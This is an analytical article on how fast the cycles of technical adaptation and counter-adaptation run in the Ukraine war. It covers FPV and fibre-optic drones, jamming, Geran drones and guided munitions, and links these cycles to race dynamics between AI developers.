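# How fast adaptation cycles in wartime technology shape AI race dynamics

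## What an adaptation cycle is and how it bears on AI races

In an adaptation cycle, one side in a war changes its equipment, the enemy finds a way to counter the change, and the first side has to change again. Armies have fought this way since industry began to reshape war in the nineteenth century, but the cycles have been very fast in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, mostly in drones and the means of stopping them. According to *Innovation and Adaptation*, Bolton and Nagl's review of the war's third year for the US Army War College, drone strikes cause more than 60 percent of the losses among front-line systems.

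Much of this fighting involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that operators steer using the picture from an onboard camera. Jamming drowns out the radio or satellite signals that a weapon depends on. An FPV drone with an ordinary radio link is nearly useless once a jammer covers its frequency, so both sides have a constant reason to change their radios and jammers. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, compares the result to two species that shape each other's evolution. His study *Adaptation War*, published in 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, is the fullest recent attempt to describe the process.

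The war also interests people who study competition in advanced AI because it is an ongoing example of rivals who can't safely stop adapting. Race dynamics are the tendency of competitors to take risks they would avoid if their rivals were not advancing too. A company that would rather test a product for another month may release it now because it expects a competitor to release first if it waits, and the competitor may be reasoning the same way.

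### One round, with dates

In an invented round between two armies, Blue attacks with FPV drones, and Red's jammers have begun to bring most of them down. On 1 March Blue's units in one sector switch to drones that use a new radio frequency, which Red's jammers don't cover. For five days Red's soldiers blame the extra losses on bad luck. On 6 March an officer checks with neighbouring units and reports that the jammers have stopped working. Red's engineers find the new frequency by examining a crashed drone, and on 24 March Red fields the first jammer that works against it. Blue's engineers need until 5 April to move that sector's drones to another frequency, which ends the round.

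Meanwhile, on 12 March, Blue sends out a software update that steadies the camera picture and has nothing to do with Red. Blue also keeps distributing the radio that appeared in one sector on 1 March, until its last drone unit receives it on 20 May.

The whole round took 35 days. But people also use the word "cycle" for at least three other periods in these events, and the lengths differ widely.

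| Duration | Starts | Ends | Length here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification interval | One change to Blue's drones | The next change to them | 11 days, then 24 |
| Countermeasure time | Red first meets the new drone, 1 March | Red has a working jammer in use, 24 March | 23 days |
| Time to spread | Blue's first unit has the new radio, 1 March | Blue's last unit has it, 20 May | 80 days |

A short modification interval is, on its own, weak evidence about the enemy. Blue's camera update cut the interval to 11 days but had no effect on Red. SCSP reports that Ukrainian drone units can often update their software daily and change tactics every week or two. Those figures measure the time between a unit's own changes and don't show how long the Russian response takes.

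Countermeasure time sets how long an advantage lasts. It is measured from the first encounter, so it includes the five days before Red's soldiers understood what was happening. Starting the clock only when they noticed would make an army that was slow to notice look quick. Blue held its advantage for 23 days in this round, then went 12 days without it. If Blue's engineers had already prepared the next frequency, those 12 days would have shrunk to almost nothing, even if Red had responded just as quickly.

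Spread is the duration people most easily forget, I suspect because the inventive units get the press coverage. On 5 April, Blue's leading sector has already dropped the March radio while most of the army is still waiting for it. The radio is still useful to those waiting units because Red's new jammer also has to spread, and the radio works wherever the jammer has not arrived. A large army is therefore fighting several rounds at once at any given time.

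Fielding a new device widely may also matter more than having it first, because an army that builds the first working version can still face more of them than it fields. Ryan describes the Russians as fast followers who copy Ukrainian methods that work and can scale up a change faster than Ukraine can. Bolton and Nagl likewise find that Russia has copied Ukrainian drone innovations and in some cases outpaced them.

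Real rounds of adaptation are harder to separate. Ryan described an example for Australia's Lowy Institute in March 2025. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio link to jam. Ukrainian units countered them with interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, and kept the interceptors much cheaper than the Russian drones they brought down. Russian units then studied the videos that Ukrainians posted online, flew higher, repainted their drones and began to dodge, and Russian industry spread these changes quickly. Anyone timing only the contest between radios and jammers would have missed the Ukrainian response, because it used a different technology.

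### Innovation in peace, adaptation in war

Scholars of military change usually distinguish innovation, which armed forces do in peacetime, from adaptation, which they do under fire. In *Military Adaptation in War* (2011), the historian Williamson Murray writes that peacetime planners have time to think, but no "interactive, adaptive opponent who is trying to kill us". Wartime commanders have little time, but they can see what fails in combat. This helps only if somebody identifies the lesson and the institution learns it, and Murray does not take that for granted.

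In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen drew mainly on American military policy between 1905 and 1960. He found that peacetime innovation came slowly, through analysis and the politics of promotion, and that the fog of war and the urgency of combat held innovation back in wartime. He defined innovation as a major change in how one of a service's main combat arms fights, or the creation of a new arm. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Adapt Innovate and Adapt Some More* points out that he accepted such innovation could happen in wartime. Theo Farrell, a scholar of war studies, defines adaptation as a change to strategy, force generation, or plans and operations in response to operational challenges. His *Improving in War* (2010) traces it through successive British brigades in Helmand, Afghanistan, which tried different ways of using combat power between 2006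 and 2009.

Adaptation and innovation differ in size as well as timing, and Ukraine has made a large change in the middle of a war. In February 2024, two years into the full-scale war, it made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces. Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) that this meets Rosen's test for major innovation, and that the limits on speed Rosen described were those of a pre-digital military. The first claim seems right. The second rests on a single country that was fighting for survival with parts it could buy commercially, and it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from digital technology and how much from fear.

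Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer, argues in *On Flexibility* (2011) that efforts to predict the future battlefield generally fail. He instead recommends building forces that recover quickly from surprise, according to a summary in the magazine Israel Defense. Ryan adds a phase between peace and war, a short and mostly mental shift that institutions have to prepare for in advance. His example is the US Navy, whose pre-war habits of learning helped it overcome Japan's initial advantages in 1942.

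Murray's counter-example is the Royal Air Force, which before the Second World War and in its early years failed to deal with the difficulty of finding its targets, let alone hitting them. He and a co-author suspected that services careless with evidence in peacetime stay careless in war. Combat feedback can replace trials only if someone collects it honestly, and Murray also warns that adaptation brings risk whenever battle conditions are hard to approximate.

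### Boyd's loop and its limits

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) comes up in most discussions of speed in war. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and air force colonel, developed it from air combat. A pilot sees the other aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it, then has a new situation to observe. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) describes the loop in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025) as one of the most cited and most debated ideas in modern military thought.

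In his briefing slides, published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Air University Press, 2018), Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's loop. He reasoned that the slower side's picture of events would be out of date by the time it formed, causing confusion and disorder. Boyd wanted to lengthen the time the opponent took to act as well as shorten his own, so Greenwood and Hoffman stress in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* that he cared about relative tempo rather than speed alone.

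His later version of the loop is more detailed than the usual diagram, a circle of four arrows that he never drew. In it, a decision is a hypothesis and an action tests it. This part fits technical change well. Blue's new frequency was a guess about what Red could not jam, and the guess was correct until 24 March.

The rest of Boyd's model fits technical adaptation less well. In his model the loser is defeated by confusion, but a jammer tuned to the wrong band fails however calm its operator is. A pilot also performs all four steps alone, in seconds. In a technical round, soldiers observe, engineers work out what has changed, officials decide what to buy and factories act, and much of the delay comes from the handovers between them. The loop also leaves out the 80 days that a change needs to spread across an army. The JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for the study of air power, notes that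 the model suited a constrained setting with limited inputs, and that armed forces, businesses and technologists have since applied it well beyond that setting.

Greenwood and Hoffman admire Boyd but say he left out risk, and they make it an explicit part of the decision in their own version of the loop. This matters because a model that rewards speed and leaves out risk cannot show when going faster is a mistake. Cavanaugh (2021) argues in *The Weakness of OODA* that faith in the loop makes people aim for speed and shuts out their other options. *OODA Versus ASDA* defends the Australian Army's alternative as more relevant to current combat. In that alternative, a force acts, senses, decides and adapts, learning about a complex problem by interacting with it, which is closer to what Blue did on 1 March.

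Even the founding example is disputed. The journalist James Fallows wrote in 1979 that Boyd's cycles explained why American F-86 fighters had consistently beaten MiG-15s that were supposedly better aircraft. Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* says Spiller, of the US Army's staff college, challenged Boyd's analysis of that air war in the early 1980s.

### Fast rounds and fast shots

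Boyd's loop has also encouraged people to confuse the speed of adaptation with the tempo of engagements. An adaptation cycle takes weeks or months and changes what equipment an army has. Engagement tempo is the seconds or minutes available to decide on one attack with the equipment already in hand. Within a few paragraphs, Zhuiko's article in Small Wars Journal reports that Delta, Ukraine's shared digital map of the battlefield, helps to cut the time from detecting a target to striking it, often to minutes, and that Ukraine now innovates in months instead of decades. Both claims can be true, but faster strikes are not evidence of faster innovation, or vice versa.

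The speed of adaptation and the speed of the decision to fire can change independently. Blue could replace its radios every month and still let an operator watch a building for twenty minutes before attacking. A ship's missile defence could go unmodified for ten years and still give its crew only seconds to respond. The claim that AI will speed up war is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that software will help engineers produce the next weapon sooner, or that it will shorten the decision to fire, which is how the JAPCC sees writers using Boyd's loop in discussions of AI.

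The difference between engagement tempo and the adaptation cycle matters most for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A drone that only holds its course towards a vehicle its operator has picked is not an autonomous weapon. Commanders might want autonomy because an attack leaves no time for a person to decide, which is a matter of engagement tempo. They might also want it because the enemy has learned to jam the link between operator and drone, in which case the pressure comes from the adaptation cycle, even if the operator has plenty of time to decide.

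### What the cases have to answer

Blue's 23 good days are some evidence that short cycles favour the attacker, but Red could have opened the round instead with a new jammer and had good days of its own. The question is whether speed shifts the offence-defence balance (how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending) or only makes it swing more often.

Another question is whether short cycles cut testing and safety margins. A safety margin is the gap between how reliable a system has proved to be and how reliable it must be to avoid unacceptable harm. If Blue had tested its new radio for 30 days, and Red had found the same frequency through its own research in the meantime, the test would have outlasted the 23-day advantage it was meant to protect. This pressure to shorten testing is where the war most resembles the formal models of races between AI developers. The resemblance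 is imperfect, because a rival's new AI model does not stop an older one from working the way a jammer stops a drone.

The last question is whether short adaptation cycles lead armies to take people out of decisions to attack. Answering it requires finding out, in each case, whether an army handed a decision to software because its operators had lost their signal, had too little time, or were too few.

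## Jamming and counter-jamming at the front line

The contest between short-range drones and jammers in Ukraine is the closest real match for the hypothetical round between Blue and Red. It has run since 2022, and most of its main steps can be dated at least approximately.

Neither side had many drones when the full-scale invasion began. Ryan's *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies* describes Ukrainian drone operators offering their services to friends in the army during the battle for Kyiv. Large military drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 became famous in those first months, then gave way to hobby drones and, increasingly during 2023, to FPV drones that crash into their targets. According to Oleksandra Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, seven Ukrainian companies built about 5,000 drones in 2022. In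 2025 more than 500 companies built 4.5 million FPV drones.

### Radio against radio

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one that carries the operator's commands to the drone and one that carries the camera picture back. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency of one of these links. Near the target, the drone is much closer to the jammer than to its operator, so the noise drowns out the commands. By December 2023 both armies had invested heavily in jamming, and Ukraine was losing an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 drones a month, according to Breaking Defense's *'They're also learning'* (2023), a report from an electronic warfare conference.

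The simplest reply to jamming is to change frequency. A jammer affects only the frequencies it transmits on, and spreading its power over more of them leaves less for each. Molloy found that FPV drones mostly used two control bands in 2023 but a range many times wider by 2025. Both sides then needed far more jammers to cover that range, and their coverage along the front still has gaps. An attacker who changes frequency needs a different radio in each drone, but the defender then needs another jammer at every place worth protecting. This helps explain why changing frequency kept working even though the enemy could soon identify the new one.

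Early drones sent analogue video, which a soldier with a portable receiver on the right frequency could watch to see where an incoming drone was heading. Digital video with frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver switch frequencies together, made this much harder. Operators also began relaying commands through a second drone to extend their range, and some drones now use mobile phone networks. Others carry terminal guidance, software that steers by camera over the last stretch, so losing the radio link close to the target matters less.

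An army can also defeat a jammer by destroying it. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, described in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) how Russian forces use drones to locate Ukrainian jammers, radars and drone pilots, then hit them with artillery, glide bombs and other drones. One of Molloy's interviewees said that Ukrainian forces often send a single drone to destroy the jamming station, and that ordinary FPV drones follow once the station is gone. The first drone can get through because it doesn't use radio.

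### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass cable about as thick as a human hair while it flies, and the commands and video travel along it. Radio detectors don't pick the drone up, and even a better jammer would have no radio signal to block. The drone can also fly down a stairwell or into a cellar where a radio link would break. Each earlier change had only moved the radio signal somewhere the jammers didn't reach, so a better jammer could in principle catch up.

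Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert known as Flash, documented the first Russian fibre-optic drones on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainians reproduced them a week later, according to Molloy. Ukrainians may have had the idea first. One interviewee told her that their company built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, but a 500-metre reel of cable cost $1,000 at the time. Russia was the first to use the drones in quantity, starting in August 2024 against the Ukrainian force that had crossed into Russia's Kursk region.

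That force relied on one supply road. Vlad Sutea's 2026 Atlantic Council article, *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, and that fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position there unsustainable before it withdrew in March 2025. Sutea also found that a disproportionate share of Russian fibre-optic attacks took place in Kursk. He based that finding on videos published by Russian war bloggers, so it is better evidence of where the attacks happened than of how often they succeeded.

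Copying the fiber-optic drone took a week, but equipping the Ukrainian army with it took more than two years. In November 2024, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine develops unjammable fiber optic FPV attack drone* (2024) described a new Ukrainian model as catching up with technology Russia had begun using in August. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, still conceded that Russia led in both numbers and range, according to Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025). In January 2026 he said Ukraine was "catching up".

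The delay had mostly industrial causes. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), Russia bought finished cable reels from China and adapted its drones to fit them, while Ukrainian firms had to teach themselves to make reels, mostly on homemade machines. Even a momentary power cut could ruin a batch. One crew commander described a vehicle making three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. A Ukrainian military analyst estimated that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front. Sutea, writing a month later, was more upbeat, noting that Ukraine had approved more than 80 fibre-optic models and now led in some respects. Both accounts can be right, since approving many models doesn't ensure that a given battalion has enough working drones.

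Supply then grew quickly. The Ukrainian armed forces received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through the state procurement agency in 2025 and more than 92 percent as many again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total* (2026). By September, fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, as Taisiia Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026). The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its share is not directly comparable with the 15 percent for the whole front.

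Russian changes can spread slowly too. The Institute for the Study of War noted that Russian sources published the first footage of cable-guided Molniya drones, a cheap fixed-wing type, on 13 and 14 September 2025. On 19 November 2026 Beskrestnov said Russian forces had stepped up their use in several areas in recent days. He said the first attempts a year earlier had not caught on, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). Wider use came 14 months after the first footage.

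### Answers to the cable

The cable makes the drone heavier and less agile, and it snags in woodland. In the overgrown parts of Kursk, operators had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns. Molloy's interviewees also said discarded cable lay so thick on the ground around the city of Pokrovsk that it wrapped around the wheels and tracks of vehicles and stopped them.

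Most countermeasures against fiber-optic drones are physical. Soldiers interviewed in UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?* listed concealment, nets over dugouts, shotguns, and changes to supply routes. Because there is no radio signal to detect, one Ukrainian drone regiment began using small radars to find the drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's mobile radars outwit Russia's jam-proof fiber-optic drones in latest interception*. Interceptor drones also came into use against them, as Ryan described for the Lowy Institute.

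Ukrainian troops have also attacked the cable. The drone leaves its cable on the ground behind it, where a turning strand of barbed wire can catch and break it. Militarnyi's *Russians Discover Ukrainian Solution to Fiber-Optic Drones* described a 150-metre battery-powered barrier of this kind. An unbroken line along a front of roughly 1,100 kilometres would take more than 7,000 of these barriers, each needing power and repair under fire. On 1 October 2026 Amos Chapple reported in *'Smart Barbed Wire'* that Ukraine was using a fence-like device that snags and cuts the cables.

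The countermeasure time in this round is hard to say because it depends on what counts as a countermeasure. Shotguns were already bringing down some drones in Kursk, and counting them would make it a matter of months. If a countermeasure has to stop a cable drone the way a jammer stops a radio drone on its frequency, there still isn't one, more than two and a half years after Beskrestnov's report. Sutea finds no single solution either.

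The range of fibre-optic drones is also growing. It was usually 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, but Molloy reports later cases of 40 to 50, and Russia is said to be reaching 65. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones* (Safronov, 2026) reports that a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100 kilometres on the Russian market in November 2026. These sales are weak evidence of how far Russian units fly their drones, because longer cables weigh more and leave less room for explosives and batteries.

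Radio drones are still in use because Ukrainian units could not get enough cable drones, and because radio drones are lighter and more agile. Each side therefore has to keep its jammers running against radio drones while it puts up nets and wire against cable drones.

### Satellite-guided weapons that fell behind

Drone units can often change their own radios and software. Western satellite-guided weapons depended on manufacturers in other countries for such changes, and in 2023 Russian jamming made several of these weapons less effective.

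Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses satellite signals to steer itself to a set of coordinates. These signals are very faint when they reach the shell. In Business Insider's *Russia's jamming of American weapons in Ukraine* (2024), Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist at RUSI, described jamming them as "blasting" the receiver with noise until it loses its position.

Two accounts agree that the shells' accuracy then collapsed, but they differ on how fast. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a committee of the US Congress in March 2024 that 70 percent of the shells hit their targets at first and only 6 percent did six weeks later. His *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024) credits the figures to Watling. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments, which put the hit rate above 50 percent in early 2023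 and below 10 percent several months later. The Ukrainian assessors also warned that crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and that observers did not see many of them land, so the final percentage is imprecise.

Jamming was probably not the only reason Ukrainian gunners gave up on the Excalibur shell, which also needed special calculations and programming that ordinary shells didn't. They had largely stopped firing it before the United States ended deliveries in late 2023. The assessments concluded that the existing versions would not regain their potential unless the Pentagon and the manufacturers fixed them.

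JDAM bombs, which aircraft drop and which also use satellite guidance, lost accuracy to jamming too, but Ukraine kept using them. They reached the front in February 2023 and surprised the Russians. Within weeks their success rate fell, and some missed by more than a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May. Russia added jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached a low in July, though it stayed above 60 percent for much of the year. By the Post's dates, Russia responded within weeks, the American fix came about three months after the bombs were introduced, and the next low point came roughly two months after that.

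Ukrainians also found ways around the jamming without involving the manufacturers. Before firing HIMARS, an American rocket system, they sometimes sent drones to destroy known jammers nearby. Britain's Storm Shadow missile was less affected because it doesn't navigate by satellite alone.

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the slow updates. Ukrainian officials told the Post that the process was too bureaucratic, and one said that Washington did not respond to Kyiv's feedback on Excalibur. A senior American defence official said fixes sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. Patt blamed the way the Pentagon manages software. He argued that programmers can easily change a program during development, but that once it is inside a weapon, it is cut off from the people and tools that could change it. He added that Ukrainian units with their own programmers got about 50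 percent "efficiency" from their drones, against barely 20 percent for units that relied on companies. He didn't define efficiency, and units with programmers may also have had more money and better pilots. Still, the gap is large and consistent with the difference between JDAM and Excalibur.

### How long a cycle lasts

The most widely available evidence on the speed of the front-line contest is a few figures that officers and analysts have given in speeches and interviews. Two come from the conference that Breaking Defense covered, two from Patt's testimony, and two from an early 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), in which David Axe collected them. One comes from Molloy's interviews and another from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, a September 2026 report from a defence forum in Kyiv.

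| Who gave it, and when | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blythe Crawford, Royal Air Force, December 2023 | 8 weeks | Modification interval |
| Iaroslav Kalinin, Ukrainian reserve officer and entrepreneur, December 2023 | 2 months | Time until a drone type is obsolete |
| Jack Watling, cited by Patt in March 2024 | 3 months | Time until a radio needs reprogramming or replacing |
| Jack Watling, cited by Patt in March 2024 | 2 weeks | Time until countermeasures to a new weapon emerge |
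| Samuel Bendett, CNA think tank, summer 2025 | 2 weeks to 3 months | Time to develop new drones and new defences, for both sides |
| David Kirichenko, war correspondent, summer 2025 | "A few months", at times a few weeks | A full round, though his example is a change of frequency |
| Anonymous interviewee of Molloy's, 2024–2026 | Weekly | Any change in the contest |
| Maria Berlinska, head of the Victory Drones project, September 2026 | Several months | General state of front-line technology |

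Only Watling's two-week figure comes close to measuring how long countermeasures take. Even that figure covers only the time until countermeasures first emerge, which may be long before they are in general use. Most of the other figures describe how often people change their equipment, or how soon they feel they must.

The numbers are also less independent than they look. Patt's testimony covers radios, new weapons, shells and programmers, but a footnote attributes all of his Ukrainian examples to Watling. Estimates can also get shorter when they are repeated. Axe opens by saying that analysts estimate the cycle at "just a few weeks", yet Bendett gave him a range of up to three months and Kirichenko said it was typically a few months. Axe later says the war moves 12 times faster than an American development cycle of three or four years, which implies a cycle of three or four months.

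The figures also don't get shorter over time. Officers cited eight weeks in 2023, and Berlinska cited several months in 2026. Ryan reported in March 2025 that adaptation had intensified over the previous year. These estimates don't show that, but they measure different things, so they can't rule it out either.

Some of the people who supply these figures benefit if others believe adaptation is fast. Kalinin was an entrepreneur as well as an officer, and companies that sell upgrades do better when armies think last season's model is useless. Berlinska was speaking at an event that an association of Ukrainian arms makers helped organise, and UNITED24 Media is a state-backed outlet. Ryan, in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, warns that much of the data analysts use comes from drone units, which are always looking for resources. Molloy's interviewees were anonymous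 and had less reason to advertise, but nobody can check what they said.

Successes also reach the public more easily than failures, such as a switch to a new frequency that Russian jammers already covered. Impressions of how long a cycle usually takes leave out changes that the enemy has not fully answered, such as cable drones, because those cycles have not ended. This makes cycles seem shorter than they are. Secrecy may have the opposite effect, since armies hide fixes that still work. Watling left unit names and equipment numbers out of his 2025 paper for security reasons.

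A study that counted dated changes would settle much of this, but none seems to exist. It would need the date each change first appeared, the date of the first effective response, and some record of the changes that failed. The nearest thing is a count of new models. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry approved 413 drone systems in the first half of 2026, over 73 percent more than in the same period of 2024. The industry is clearly very busy, but the count doesn't measure how long any of those drones stayed useful or whether a given model responded to anything the Russians had done.

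Without such a count, the best check on the estimates is the few episodes with dates. The JDAM round fits them well, and so does an episode from the winter of 2025–26 that Axe describes. From October, Russian vehicles advanced under thick fog that blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones, and in early November they broke into the defences around Pokrovsk. Ukrainian units then fitted thermal cameras, which see through fog, to a large share of their drones. Russian gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December and fell to about 10 by the end of the year. Axe credits the cameras, though heavy Russian losses and changing weather may have contributed. Either way, Ukraine seems to have responded within a month or two.

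The estimates are least accurate where a change depended on new factories or a new supply of parts. Ukraine needed more than two years to move from its first copies of the Russian cable drone to large-scale use, and Russia took over a year to spread the cable to its Molniya drones. "Two weeks to three months" fairly describes how often front-line units and small workshops can change a radio, camera or software, but it is a poor guide to how quickly a whole army can adopt something new.

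## Long-range attack drones and the defences against them

Russia changes its long-range drones at two main factories instead of hundreds of front-line workshops, so these changes are a better test of how fast a whole country can adapt. The Geran, which Russia developed from the Iranian Shahed, began as a propeller-driven flying bomb that followed a preset route and crashed into a fixed target. Four years later, some models have jet engines, and distant operators can steer them by video.

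CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, by Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera, gives the fullest dated account of these changes. Russia received its first Shaheds in mid-August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered the first known wreck near Kupiansk on 13 September. About two months later, Russia agreed to pay Iran $1.75 billion for the right to build the drones at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. A factory in Izhevsk began making its own version in 2023. Its drones tend to be better finished than those from Alabuga, which improvises more.

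Cheap drones let Russia strike more often. In the RUSI study *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) found that Ukraine's energy grid made up as much as 70 percent of Russia's long-range targets after October 2022. Russia sent Shaheds against smaller sites such as substations and kept its cruise missiles for major power plants.

### Guns and jammers

Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h (Mukhina, 2026), slow enough to hit with machine guns. Ukraine formed mobile fire groups, small teams that drive to where the drones are likely to pass and shoot them down. In November 2023 Russia began painting Gerans black to hide them at night. Alabuga at first painted only the undersides, which CSIS takes as a sign that the change was not yet standard.

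In the same month, a Geran came down with a mobile phone modem taped to its tail. Ukrainian analysts think it was reporting its position over Ukraine's own phone network. If the reports stopped partway, Russian planners could guess that air defences were nearby and send later drones around them. By June 2025, 19 months later, almost all Gerans carried a more developed version. A Geran with a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, came down in September 2024, but CSIS found no sign that Russia made the terminals standard equipment.

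Ukraine's other cheap defence was jamming. Gerans navigate by satellite, and when they lose the signal they estimate their position from their own movements, which becomes less accurate the further they fly. A Ukrainian Air Force official said in early 2026 that electronic warfare could stop nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. This is consistent with the Kyiv Independent's report on one large attack in 2025, in which Ukraine shot down 270 drones and missiles and jammed another 208. That attack still killed three people in Kyiv.

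Russia responded with antennas that can ignore signals from the direction of a jammer. The more elements such an antenna has, the more jammers it can ignore at once. Geran antennas had four elements in 2023 and eight by January 2025. A 16-element version appeared by March 2025, a different 16-element layout came three months later, and more types had appeared by the end of the year.

CSIS says the feedback loop between operators and Russian engineers takes weeks. Its main evidence is a Geran that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025, a week after a factory had installed the drone's satellite receiver. That shows how fast a finished drone can reach the battlefield, but not how fast engineers can learn from a failure and change the design. The antenna dates are better evidence of that, and even in the busiest period they are two to three months apart.

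Some changes may also have made the drones worse. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent that May. An apparently Russian technical report attributed the rise to a flaw in a new eight-element antenna, and engineers had an improved layout in use by January 2025. But CSIS could confirm the flawed antenna only on other weapons, not on Gerans, so the cause of the rise is still uncertain. The higher rate didn't last, and RBC-Ukraine's *New tech, new threat* (2025) explains why Ukraine was stopping a smaller share of the drones by 2025.

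The number of drones was part of the problem. In May 2025 Russia was building about 2,700 Gerans a month and 2,500 Gerberas, which are mostly decoys, according to the Kyiv Independent. Decoys use up the defenders' time and ammunition. They also make the official interception rate harder to interpret, because shooting one down can raise the rate without stopping a warhead.

### Interceptors, then jets

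Anti-aircraft missiles are scarce and expensive, and machine guns have a short range. Interceptor drones gave Ukraine a cheap way to chase Geran attack drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian data journalism site Texty, found that interceptors proved themselves in combat in 2025 and began to work at scale in 2026. Interceptor crews flew nearly 55 percent more sorties in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. Russia launched 2,500 drones in the week of 11–17 May, and then its attacks declined.

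Russia tried several ways to protect its drones. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukrainian military intelligence in December 2025 described Geran drones carrying an old air-to-air missile to attack the aircraft and helicopters that hunted them. Others carried a jammer at the back to disrupt interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, would not call the jammer a "super innovation".

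Russian engineers had improved the Shahed a great deal by changing one part at a time, but making it much faster forced them to redesign the whole aircraft. An Iranian jet-powered Shahed appeared over Ukraine in January 2024, and Russia began using its own version, the Geran-3, in June 2025, according to thepublic.info's *Russia upgrades Geran drones to increase speed through Ukrainian interceptors*. The Geran-3 could reach roughly 500 km/h, but it kept the original airframe, which was too weak for the forces at that speed. The Geran-5, shaped more like a cruise missile, first flew in combat in early January 2026. The stronger Geran-4 also arrived in 2026, and Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia uses it to counter interceptors, according to Odessa Journal's *Defence Intelligence publishes details of Russian Geran-4 drone*. In August, Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia had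 stopped making the Geran-3.

Harasym and colleagues put the number of jet-powered drones launched at about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Ukrainian intelligence had reported in early 2025 that Russia was setting up a production line for jet-powered Gerans, so Russia had been preparing its response to the interceptors for well over a year, not the roughly two months that the launch figures alone suggest. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's military and political leaders for failing to anticipate it. There were warning signs, since Russia had been launching jets at Ukraine for two and a half years.

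Faster drones are harder to intercept because an interceptor must be fast enough to catch them and has less time to do so. A drone flying at 185 km/h needs about six and a half minutes to cover 20 kilometres, and one flying at 500 km/h needs less than two and a half. The move to faster drones took years to prepare and shortened the time available for an engagement by minutes. In *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, Vivdych (2026) describes the danger mainly as one of cost. Ukraine's missiles can still bring jet drones down, but these drones threaten the cheaper defences that keep the whole system affordable.

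### Taking the wreckage apart

Much of Ukraine's knowledge of these changes comes from crashed drones. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, October 2026) describes a visit to an institution under Ukraine's Defence Ministry where specialists dismantle Russian weapons. The Kyiv Independent, which published the article, agreed not to name the institution or the people in it.

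The researchers first record a drone's basic features, then take it apart to map its internal systems, trace the components to their manufacturers and work out what each part does. They look for weaknesses that a countermeasure could exploit and try to predict what Russian engineers will do next. The propeller-driven Gerans still look like the Shaheds of 2022, so most of the changes are visible only when the drones are taken apart.

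The newest part on the table, found a week or two earlier, was a magnetometer, a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field. The researchers suspected it could keep a drone on course while its satellite navigation was jammed, but they were still investigating its purpose and whether Russia might use it widely.

Finding the part showed that Russia was trying something, but Ukraine still had to learn how much the drone relied on it. Even if Ukraine fully understood the part, it might not find a countermeasure. Jamming satellite signals would not affect a magnetometer, which doesn't use them. If the sensor turned out to matter, Ukraine might have to mislead it in some other way or shoot the drone down. Russian engineers have a similar problem, because fitting a sensor to a few drones is much easier than fitting it to thousands.

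The researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can introduce further modifications after two or three. Russia may therefore change the drone again while Ukraine is still working on a countermeasure to the previous version. "When the Russians see that the effectiveness is decreasing, they introduce other technologies," one of the researchers told Laichter.

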